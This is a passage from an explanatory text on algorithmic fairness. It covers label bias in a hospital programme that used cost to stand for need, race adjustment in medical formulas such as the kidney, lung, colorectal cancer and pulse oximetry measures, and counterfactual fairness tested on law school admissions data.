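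Because of these difficulties, some critics deny that the theorems show much about fairness. Ben Green and Lily Hu wrote in 2018 that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Corbett-Davies and Goel similarly say that the theorems mainly reveal conflicts among flawed criteria. If fairness does not require equal false positive rates, a score can be fair without them, and there is no dilemma.

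The criticism is right that the theorems concern numbers in a table, and that it takes a separate argument to connect any of those numbers to what people owe each other. But it does not answer the complaint that made ProPublica's article famous. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to be wrongly flagged, and the extra days in jail are a burden even if no better score was available. Kleinberg and colleagues take the conditions to express natural ideas of fairness, and conclude that almost any risk score will be open to a reasonable complaint of bias. Someone can accept this and still think that one complaint is more serious than another, or that it would be better to change what happens to people who are flagged, for instance by offering them drug treatment or help with housing instead of jail. Green has since argued that such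 reforms offer a way out of the dilemma.

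## A hospital programme that used cost to stand for need

The theorems about COMPAS concern how a score should treat different groups, taking the recorded outcome as given. But a score can predict its recorded outcome well for everyone and still be unfair if that outcome is the wrong thing to predict. American hospitals used one such score, which predicted the cost of a patient's treatment, to find patients who needed extra care. It passed over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected.

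### The programme and the score

Many American hospitals run care management programmes that give patients with complex health problems dedicated nurses and extra doctor's appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose whom to enrol. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a large academic hospital's use of one of the largest commercial products. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

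The study covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. The software scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, which gave age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. Race was not an input. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

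### Equal costs, unequal illness

The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

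Black patients received less care than white patients with the same level of illness, so Black patients with the same costs as white patients were sicker. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for white patients.

Suppose Carol and Denise both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and heart failure. Carol sees specialists regularly, and her insurer paid $12,000 for her care last year. Denise works shifts and has no car, so she often puts off appointments, and her insurer paid $9,600. If nothing changes, each patient's care will cost about as much next year as it did last year, and a good model will predict this. A hospital programme that enrols everyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000 will take Carol and leave out Denise, who is just as ill and gets less treatment.

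Suppose the same pattern holds for whole groups, and insurers spend $3,000 a year on each chronic condition of a white patient but $2,400 on each condition of a Black patient. A white patient reaches the threshold with four conditions, while a Black patient needs five. The model can produce this result without data on race, because it can predict Denise's lower costs from her past bills. Predicting costs more accurately would not help her.

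Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in spending. Even insured patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work, and these obstacles are more common among poorer people. Black patients may also trust the health system less or get worse treatment from it. In one trial the study cites, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

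A test that only compared selection rates would have missed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to qualify automatically. Under the four-fifths rule, this would look like a disparity against white patients. But Black patients were also sicker on average, with 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2, so even more of them would have qualified if the hospital had selected by illness.

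### Training on other targets

To estimate how many Black patients the score had missed, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They replaced white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model would probably not reach 46.5%, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which nobody could have known in advance, and never moved a sick white patient up from below the threshold.

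Retraining gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained three models without race as an input, each with a different target, and tested them on patients who were not in the training data. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
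| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, so which model is more accurate depends on what the hospital wants to predict.

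Doctors corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those the hospital enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If doctors had instead picked the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions from among those with similar scores, the share would have been 26.9%.

### Was cost the wrong target?

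In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software under the name Impact Pro. They told the company either to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do".

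Cost is the right target for some purposes. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) points out that forecasts of spending can help an insurer set prices, but may be a poor way to find people who would benefit from more care. Hospitals had a reason to use cost, since the programme was partly meant to save money and the most expensive patients might offer the largest savings. However, Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes mainly prevent medical emergencies, and increase spending on some other kinds of care. Even a hospital that cared only about savings would therefore have had reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs.

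The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect target too. A condition usually enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis among the ways medical data can understate illness in groups with poor access to care. If this affected Black patients more, the real gap in illness was larger than the study measured. The number of conditions also doesn't measure how much someone would benefit from the programme. Some of the sickest patients may be too ill for extra appointments to make much difference, although hospitals assume that the sickest would benefit most.

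### Changes since 2019

The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, and left the inputs and training process unchanged. This cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The researchers and the company planned further improvements for a later version of the product.

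The rest of the industry seems to have responded more slowly. In October 2020, Casey Ross reported for the medical news site STAT that at least half a dozen other common products similarly predicted costs, and that none of the leading developers warned customers about racial disparities. In one case STAT examined, the software scored a white patient four times as high as a Black patient with very similar health problems. The consulting firm Milliman tested two of its own models for Medicare patients that year and found no sign of racial bias by the standard used in the 2019 study. Both models were based on diagnoses, which may have helped, but Milliman also had an interest in a favourable result.

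Researchers have since added the choice of target to their guidance. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* asks whether the target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs. The STANDING Together recommendations, set out in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, ask the people who document a dataset to flag targets at high risk of bias. But the answers to a checklist depend on the judgement of whoever fills it in, and *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that there is no agreed quantitative method for checking models routinely.

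### When more information makes decisions worse

Label bias is a systematic gap between the recorded target and the quantity of interest ("label" is another word for target). It undermines the common advice to give a model all the information available. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that an extra input can improve predictions of the target while worsening predictions of the quantity of interest.

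Their main example is arrest, which stands in for crime in scores like COMPAS. Imagine two districts, each with 100 occasional offenders and 100 frequent ones. Police patrol one district heavily and the other lightly, and each person's chance of arrest stays the same from year to year.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional offenders arrested last year | 30 | 5 |
| Frequent offenders arrested last year | 60 | 20 |
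| Share of those arrested who are frequent offenders | 67% | 80% |
| Share of those arrested whom police arrest again this year | 50% | 17% |

A judge who wants to protect the public should worry slightly more about a person with an arrest in the lightly policed district, since it takes more offending to get arrested there. But a model trained on arrests, with district as an input, will rate people from the heavily policed district as three times as risky. Leaving the district out would make the model worse at predicting arrests but better at identifying frequent offenders.

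The general result follows from a short calculation. Let *Y* be the true quantity and let *c* be the amount by which a new input changes a person's predicted score. If both models predict the recorded target as well as their inputs allow, then adding the input changes the average squared error in predicting *Y* by

*average of c² − 2 × average of (c × Y)*

When the target is the true quantity, the two averages are equal, so the input reduces the error. When the target is biased, the input reduces the error only if *c* tends to be higher for people with a higher *Y*, and by enough to outweigh the first term. In the example, *c* tends to be lower for people with a higher *Y*. Even when *c* is in the right direction, it increases the error if it is more than twice as large as it should be.

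Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data that protects patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one with all 150 inputs and the other with only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. A hospital with no better target than cost could still improve its choices by dropping past spending and demographic details from the inputs. The study doesn't isolate the effect of past spending, though, because the larger model also used race, which the commercial product did not.

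### Recognising a wrong target

Label bias is hard to detect when nobody has recorded the true quantity, because every standard accuracy test compares the model's predictions with the flawed target. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes quantities that an organisation could measure but doesn't, such as detailed health needs, from those that nobody can fully observe, such as crime.

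If the true quantity is expensive to measure, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring it for a small sample. A hospital could have nurses assess a few hundred patients in person and check whether Black and white patients with the same score need the same amount of care. Even a sample far too small to train a model could reveal a large gap.

For crime, researchers have to look for evidence that does not depend on the police. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study in Seattle that used surveys and field observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. It found that police arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did. Another study measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods, even for the same amount of speeding. Surveys and phone data have their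 own errors, but these do not come from where police choose to patrol.

Where no such evidence exists, developers can at least test how much their conclusions depend on the missing facts. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony cases from an American county, with real records of later arrests, to simulate later crimes under a range of assumptions. Including the neighbourhood made predictions of crime worse if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, and better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The researchers could not tell from the arrest data which was true.

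A statistical method may help in choosing among candidate targets. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, estimate how much data a neural network needs to learn the patterns in each group's records. If this amount differs greatly between the Black and white patients whom a target marks as high-risk, the target may not mean the same thing for both groups. An analysis of 1,024 patients from the hospital data showed a clear difference for total cost and no significant difference for chronic conditions. But a target could pass this test and have nothing to do with need. Broken wrists, for example, might look much the same in both groups but would be the wrong basis for enrolling patients.

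*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed conventional validity checks as a target, and that researchers should also ask whether a target is ethically adequate. This argument underrates ordinary checks, since the 2019 study exposed the problem by comparing patients' scores with how ill they were in each group. The ethical question comes earlier, when a hospital decides whether its programme is for patients who are sick or for those whose care is expensive.

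A target can also mislead because it is missing for many people. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines models that use heart tracings to predict acute coronary syndrome, a group of emergencies that includes heart attacks. It describes how an outcome that the tracing barely reveals can look predictable when it is recorded only for selected patients. Just as the Dutch student finance agency needed random visits, a hospital may need to test some patients its doctors would not normally choose, provided the test is safe.

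## Medical formulas with and without race

The hospital software predicted the wrong quantity, but even a formula that predicts the right one can mislead doctors if the same entry in a record is less informative about some patients than about others. One remedy is to add race to the formula, so that the entry can be interpreted differently for each group. American medicine has mostly done the opposite in recent years, removing race from formulas that had long used it.

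### What "no known family history" tells a doctor

People whose parent or sibling had colorectal cancer are more likely to get it, so doctors often screen them earlier or more frequently. A record that shows no family history may mean that no relative had the disease, which is mildly reassuring, but it may also mean that the patient doesn't know or that nobody asked. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, which covers 522,105 American primary care patients, found that the availability and completeness of family history information differed by sex, race, ethnicity and preferred language.

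In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom have a relative with a certain disease. Over ten years, 10% of people with an affected relative will develop the disease, compared with 2% of everyone else. Doctors have recorded this family history for 180 of the 200 in group A but only 80 of the 200 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with no known family history | 820 | 920 |
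| of whom have an affected relative | 20 | 120 |
| of whom will develop the disease | 18 | 28 |
| Risk with no known family history | 2.2% | 3.0% |

Without the family history record, a doctor would put anyone's risk at 3.6%. Having no known family history lowers the estimate to 2.2% in group A but only to 3.0% in group B. A model that ignores group would give everyone with no known family history the pooled risk of 2.6%. If a clinic screened everyone with a risk of at least 3%, that model would leave out all 920 of these people in group B, including the 28 who will fall ill. A model that took group into account would include them.

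### Predicting colorectal cancer

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, looked for this effect in data on 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, 69% of them Black and 31% white. A long-running study had recruited them between 2002 and 2009, mainly at community health centres in twelve southern states. None had a history of colorectal cancer when they joined. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history of the disease (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%). Yet a slightly higher share of Black participants developed the cancer within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%).

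The researchers built two models of ten-year risk from age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. One model left out race. The other could adjust the risk of all Black participants and weight family history differently for them. The table, calculated from the published coefficients, shows the odds of cancer for people who differ only in race and family history, relative to a white participant with no known family history. For a disease this rare, an odds ratio is nearly the same as a risk ratio.

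| | Race-blind model | Race-adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| White, no known family history | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| White, known family history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no known family history | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Black, known family history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

A known family history raised the odds of colon cancer by 80% in white participants but made almost no difference in Black participants. The race-blind model estimated a 26% increase for everyone. Emma Pierson, quoted in Technion Canada's *Considering Race In Colon Cancer Prediction Reduces Disparities*, says that leaving out race amounts to telling an algorithm to "pretend that family history is equally useful for everyone".

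The race-blind model is most likely to miss Black patients with no known family history, who made up about two-thirds of the cohort. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk under the race-blind model and 74.4% under the race-adjusted one. A health service that screened only this half would give Black participants 83 fewer of every 1,000 places if it used the race-blind model. The pattern was similar for smaller high-risk groups, down to the top 1%.

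The race-adjusted model was also better calibrated for both groups, but it was hardly better at distinguishing people who developed cancer from those who didn't. Among Black participants, the chance that the model gave a person who developed cancer a higher score than one who didn't rose only from 60.8% to 61.1%. Nearly all of the benefit came from correctly estimating each group's overall risk.

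Incomplete family histories probably explain only part of this. Among people with no known family history, Black participants had 38% higher odds of cancer. If a family history multiplies the odds by 1.8, omissions could account for the whole difference only if nearly half of these Black participants had an unreported family history. Omissions also weaken a predictor too little to explain why a reported history predicted so little, so some of the reports may have been wrong. Zink and colleagues found similar results when they coded family history differently or added education, income and insurance to the model. They attribute the higher odds partly to unequal screening, access to care and environment. Race in their model therefore both corrects for unreliable records and stands in for unmeasured causes of cancer.

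### The kidney multiplier

Critics of race in medical formulas object mainly to its use as a stand-in, and their best-known example is the kidney function equation. Doctors judge how well kidneys work by their glomerular filtration rate (GFR), roughly the volume of blood they filter each minute. Doctors can measure GFR directly by infusing a chemical and tracking how fast the body clears it, but laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly.

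*Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* reports that the two equations in common use raised estimates of kidney function for Black patients by 21.2% and 15.9%. Before 2021, laboratories typically printed two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. The equations made this adjustment because Black people had higher creatinine levels on average, which researchers attributed to greater muscle mass. The supporting data were thin, since only about 12% of the 1,628 patients in the study that produced the older equation were Black. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* notes that staff assigned ethnicity without explicit criteria, probably by skin color.

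The multiplier mattered most to patients who needed a transplant. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a kidney when their GFR falls to 20. If a white patient's creatinine gave an estimate of 18, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine would get 18 × 1.159, or 20.9. He would not start to build up waiting time until his kidneys got worse.

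In 2020 the country's main kidney organisations set up a task force. It recommended that all laboratories switch to a 2021 version of the newer equation, refitted without race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the transplant list, voted in June 2022 to ban race-based estimates. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* describes a policy, in force since January 2023, that restores the waiting time Black candidates had lost.

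HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time by June 2025. When the policy was introduced, transplants rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and did not change significantly among others. Transplant rates then declined slowly in both groups. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but the policy is a likely explanation because there was no similar rise among other candidates.

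Incomplete records also limited the remedy. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that only 109 of 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre regained any waiting time. The centre could not find the old laboratory results it needed for another 104.

*CYSTATIN C*, a review, reports that the new equation tends to underestimate GFR in Black people and slightly overestimate it in everyone else. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old equation led to the same treatment for Black and other patients with the same directly measured GFR. This objection is serious because measured GFR is what the equation is meant to estimate. Williams also cites a projection that switching to the new equation would remove a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million adults who are not Black.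 Some of them may have kidney disease and no longer know it.

Doctors may be able to avoid the choice by measuring cystatin C, another substance in the blood that reflects kidney function. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reports that race was not associated with the accuracy of equations that use cystatin C. The same review cites one research group that found only modest bias after removing race from the creatinine equation, and another that found larger bias and poorer accuracy. Both groups thought cystatin C was more promising.

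### Deciding what a healthy lung looks like

Doctors test lungs by measuring how much air a patient can blow out in one second and comparing it with a predicted normal value. Until recently, that value depended on race as well as age, sex and height. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* compares the equations for white and Black people using data from an American health survey. By the equation for white people, which predicted an average of 3.5 litres for the Black participants, 36.9% of them had impaired lungs. By the equation for Black people, which predicted an average of 3.0 litres, 9.3% did.

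Suppose two veterans of the same age, sex and height, one white and one Black, each blow out 2.6 litres. If their predicted values are 3.5 and 3.0 litres, the white veteran reaches 74% of the predicted value and the Black veteran 87%. The Department of Veterans Affairs gives its lowest disability rating for results between 71% and 80%. On this measure, only the white veteran would receive a payment.

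In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations, which are in effect a weighted average across racial groups. If everyone in the United States adopted them, about 12.5 million people could gain or lose a finding of impaired breathing. Findings of nonobstructive impairment, a broad category that usually calls for further tests, would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. Annual disability payments could change for about 413,000 veterans, rising by $1.1 billion for Black veterans and falling by about $0.5 billion for white veterans. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned these estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*.

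The same change takes opportunities away from some Black patients. About 754,000 Black adults might no longer meet the lung standards for firefighting, while 1.27 million white adults might newly meet them. Surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend removing a lung tumour from a Black patient, which could deny some patients a cure and spare others a dangerous operation.

Race-specific equations fit the measured lung volumes of healthy nonsmokers in each group, so supporters could say that they describe healthy people more accurately. But if polluted air or poor nutrition in childhood has reduced the lung capacity of many people in a group, and an equation is fitted to that group, its normal values will include the damage. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, which discusses practice in the veterans' health system, calls race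 coefficients poor proxies for such causes.

Health outcomes are a better test of the race term than fit, and so far they give it little support. According to *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, low lung function has similar implications for mortality whatever a patient's race. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* found that race-specific equations were no better than race-neutral ones at explaining breathlessness or abnormalities on chest scans. Both kinds of equation also rank patients about equally well by risk of symptoms, hospital admission and death. This last result is little help in deciding where to draw the line between healthy and impaired, because rescaling everyone's result in one group doesn't change the ranking within that group.

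### One light for every finger

Removing race from a formula cannot correct an error that comes from an instrument that never used race. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger and measuring how much is absorbed. It measures everyone the same way, but skin pigment also absorbs light, and the device tends to read too high on darker skin.

*Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* examined 748 adults with COVID-19 when a large teaching hospital moved them to intensive care. Oximeter readings were similar across ethnic groups, but measurements from arterial blood samples, which are more accurate, differed.

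| | Median oxygen saturation (arterial blood) | Breaths per minute |
|---|---|---|
| White | 94.4% | 26 |
| Black or mixed | 93.0% | 30–31 |
| Indian or Pakistani | 91.6% | 30–31 |

The faster breathing is separate evidence that the Black and South Asian patients were sicker when they were moved, probably because staff relied on the oximeter and transferred them later. The study comes from a single hospital and used ethnicity as a rough guide to skin tone.

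The same error can change a sleep apnoea diagnosis. Sleep clinics often count a pause in breathing only if the oximeter shows a large enough drop in oxygen. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that this method picked up roughly 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white ones. A 20% undercount would reduce 18 events an hour to about 14, below the 15 at which doctors usually diagnose moderate rather than mild sleep apnoea. The error will also affect any model that uses oximeter readings.

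In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended, but did not require, that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review's *Few manufacturers test pulse oximeters for skin tone bias* reports that only 25% of the summaries published with device clearances since 2016 contain any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Draft guidance published in January 2025 asks for larger trials and for both a visual scale and an objective measure of skin tone. The agency listed the new guidance only as "under construction" for fiscal year 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, meaning the agency will publish it if resources permit. The 2013 recommendations remain in place until the new guidance is final.

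### Choosing for a particular formula

One argument against race adjustment is that race is a social category that people record inconsistently, and a single coefficient covers everyone who ticks the same box, whatever their ancestry, income or neighbourhood. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes the worry that doctors will judge individuals by group averages and come to treat race as a biological fact. A coefficient can also hide an injustice. The lung equations, for example, may have made the effects of poor living conditions look like natural variation.

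But leaving race out also harms some patients, just as leaving sex out of Broward County's risk scores harmed some people. The patients a race-blind formula misjudges are harder to notice because the formula has no term for race.

Researchers can often settle which danger is greater by comparing people from different groups who get the same result from the race-blind formula, using an independent measure. That measure is directly measured GFR for kidney function, oxygen measured in arterial blood for an oximeter, and who later develops cancer for a cancer model. If the groups differ, the formula is inaccurate for at least one of them. If they don't, adding race would create an error. The race-blind cancer model fails this test, and so does the 2021 creatinine equation, though the extent is disputed. Evidence on mortality suggests that a single standard for lung function passes.

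The comparison works only if the independent measure is sound. Zink and colleagues warn that race adjustment may not help when a model learns to predict an outcome that is recorded with bias, as would happen if doctors missed more cancers in Black patients.

Even when a race-blind formula fails, adding race may not be the best fix. A clinic can record an unasked question about family history separately from an answer of "no affected relatives", a laboratory can measure cystatin C to estimate kidney function, and an engineer can test a sensor across skin tones. Each of these addresses the cause of the error more directly than race does, which makes a race term less useful. But they take time and money, and a hospital that removes race before it has a replacement should check which patients the errors will affect in the meantime.

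Accuracy also doesn't determine how a result should be used. The same lung measurement can qualify someone for a disability payment and disqualify them from fighting fires, and the consequences of a mistake differ in each case. A compensation agency and a fire department could reasonably use the same equation with different thresholds.

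## Law school admissions and counterfactual fairness

A law school has no independent measure of its applicants like the blood sample doctors can use to check a formula, because unequal opportunities may have affected every number in the applicants' files and may later affect their law school grades. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed a test for this situation in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A prediction about a person is fair, by their definition, if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Applying the test requires a theory of causes to work out what else about the person would have been different.

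### A graph of causes

The paper's main example uses a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. It records each student's race, sex, score on the entrance exam (the LSAT), grade-point average (GPA) before law school, and average grade in the first year of law school. A school wants to predict the first-year grades of new applicants without letting race or sex bias the predictions.

A causal graph has a point for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to its effects. Kusner and colleagues draw arrows from race and sex to LSAT score, GPA and first-year grades, because they think social factors bias all three. They also add an unrecorded quantity, the student's knowledge, with arrows to the same three results. No arrow connects race or sex to knowledge, so they assume that knowledge has the same distribution in every group. "Knowledge" is an odd name, since poor schooling affects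 what people know, and the quantity is closer to whatever a student would bring to any school.

Each quantity with arrows pointing to it has an equation that calculates it from its causes. Background variables are unobserved quantities that nothing else in the graph affects. Given a person's background variables and protected trait, the equations determine the rest of the record.

### The definition

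Let *A* be the protected trait, *X* the rest of the record and *U* the background variables. Let *Ŷ(a, U)* be the prediction a person with background *U* would receive if their trait were *a*. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every record (*x*, *a*), every possible prediction *y* and every other value *a′* of the trait,

*P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)*.

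Both sides concern the same person, with the same actual record. The right-hand side is calculated in three steps:

1. Infer the person's background variables from the actual record.
2. Change the protected trait and keep the background variables fixed.
3. Recompute everything downstream of the trait, including the prediction.

The simplest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to use only inputs that the protected trait does not affect, directly or indirectly, because changing the trait then changes none of the inputs. In the law school data, the only such input is the applicant's knowledge, which is not recorded, so the school has to estimate it.

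### Two applicants with the same score

Suppose a test score depends on knowledge *K* and on whether someone belongs to a disadvantaged group (*A* = 1) or not (*A* = 0):

*score = 50 + 10K − 6A*

Two applicants score 60.

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Group (*A*) | 0 | 1 |
| Actual score | 60 | 60 |
| Knowledge (*K*) | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Score in the other group | 54 | 66 |

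If the school admits everyone who scores at least 58, it applies the same rule to everyone and admits both applicants. But the first applicant would have scored 54 and been rejected if they had belonged to the disadvantaged group, so the rule is not counterfactually fair. If the school admits everyone whose *K* is at least 1.5, only the second applicant gets in, and neither applicant's decision would change if they belonged to the other group.

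A common shortcut is to change only the recorded trait, as some tests of language models do when they swap the name in a text. This gives the wrong answer for both rules. The rule on scores passes because it never uses *A*, while the rule on *K* fails because the school has to calculate *K* as (score − 50 + 6*A*)/10. Changing the second applicant's *A* from 1 to 0 while leaving her score at 60 lowers her *K* from 1.6 to 1.0, and she loses her place. If she had really belonged to the other group, she would have scored 66, and her *K* would still have been 1.6.

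Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, point out another problem with the shortcut. Changing someone's race but not their ZIP code may create a profile that hardly anyone in the real population has.

The rule on *K* also means that a model may need the protected trait to be fair in this sense. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer whose customers of one race are more likely to drive red cars but no more likely to have accidents. Aggressive drivers of every race also prefer red cars, and they have more accidents. If the insurer sets prices by colour alone, it overcharges customers of that race. If it fits a linear model to both colour and race, the race term cancels the part of the colour preference unrelated to driving, and the price depends only on aggressiveness.

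### Results on the law school data

Kusner and colleagues trained four models on 80% of the records and tested them on the rest. The error in the table is the root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of a mistake and gives large mistakes extra weight.

| Model | What it uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, GPA, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT and GPA | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | The parts of LSAT and GPA that race and sex do not predict | 0.918 |
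| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

Fair Add first predicts each student's LSAT score and GPA from race and sex alone, then uses the differences between the actual and predicted values. In the invented example, if the average *K* is 0 in both groups, the average scores are 50 and 44. The two applicants are therefore 10 and 16 points above their groups' averages.

The error of Fair K is about 6% higher than that of the full model. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because the graph assumes that race and sex also affect first-year grades, and a prediction that leaves out those effects will match the grades less closely. As with the hospital software that predicted costs, the recorded target may not be what the decision-maker should care about. The errors therefore show how much the criterion reduces accuracy in predicting grades, but they can't show which model is best at finding capable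 students.

The researchers also used their fitted graph to simulate how predictions would change if students had been a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions, and the unaware model's somewhat less. Changing sex made little difference to either model's predictions because sex had hardly any estimated effect on LSAT scores or GPA. The simulation assumed the graph was correct, so it did not test the graph.

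Later researchers have used the same survey to try to reduce the loss of accuracy. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) adjusts a finished model's predictions for Black and white students. The adjusted predictions had an error of 1.054, compared with 1.086 for Fair K in the same test. An existing method had a slightly lower error, 1.052, but scored 0.088 on the paper's measure of unfairness, compared with 0.009 for the new method. Bias may persist, according to the paper, if the inferred ability is still entangled with race.

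*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) turned the example into an admissions decision to count individual cases of discrimination. It took its cutoff from the median entry requirements at Yale and weighted GPA at 60% and the LSAT at 40%. But GPA only goes up to 4, while the LSAT in these data goes up to 48, so GPA can contribute at most 2.4 of the 21.6 available points. In practice, the decision depends almost entirely on the LSAT, even though the weights appear to favour grades, and most of any effect race has on the decision also comes through the LSAT.

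### Accepting some effects of a trait

The basic definition of counterfactual fairness removes every effect of the protected trait, which can be more than people want. In the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of men who applied to its graduate school and 35% of women. Women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and there was no such gap within departments. Kusner and colleagues suggest that a university that considers the choice of department to be under the applicant's control could accept the effect of sex on that choice and still forbid any other effect of sex on admission.

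Versions of the criterion that make this distinction are called path-specific, because they block some routes through the graph and leave others open. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, give an example in which race affects educational opportunities, and better opportunities raise test scores both by preparing students for college and by providing coaching for the test. An admissions committee might leave the preparation route open, since preparation matters for a degree, and block the coaching route.

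Suppose that of the six points the disadvantaged group loses in the invented example, four come from weaker preparation and two from a lack of coaching. A committee that blocks only the coaching route would add two points to the second applicant's score and compare 62 with the first applicant's 60. Under the basic definition, it would add all six and compare 66 with 60. The graph makes the choice between these corrections explicit, but the committee still has to make a moral judgement about what the school may hold against an applicant, much as a court judges whether a job requirement is justified.

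### Is this just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that causal modeling adds little. They prove that counterfactually fair predictions have the same distribution in every group, assuming that background variables are independent of the protected trait. In the invented example, *K* has the same distribution in both groups, so a cutoff of 1.5 admits the same share of each.

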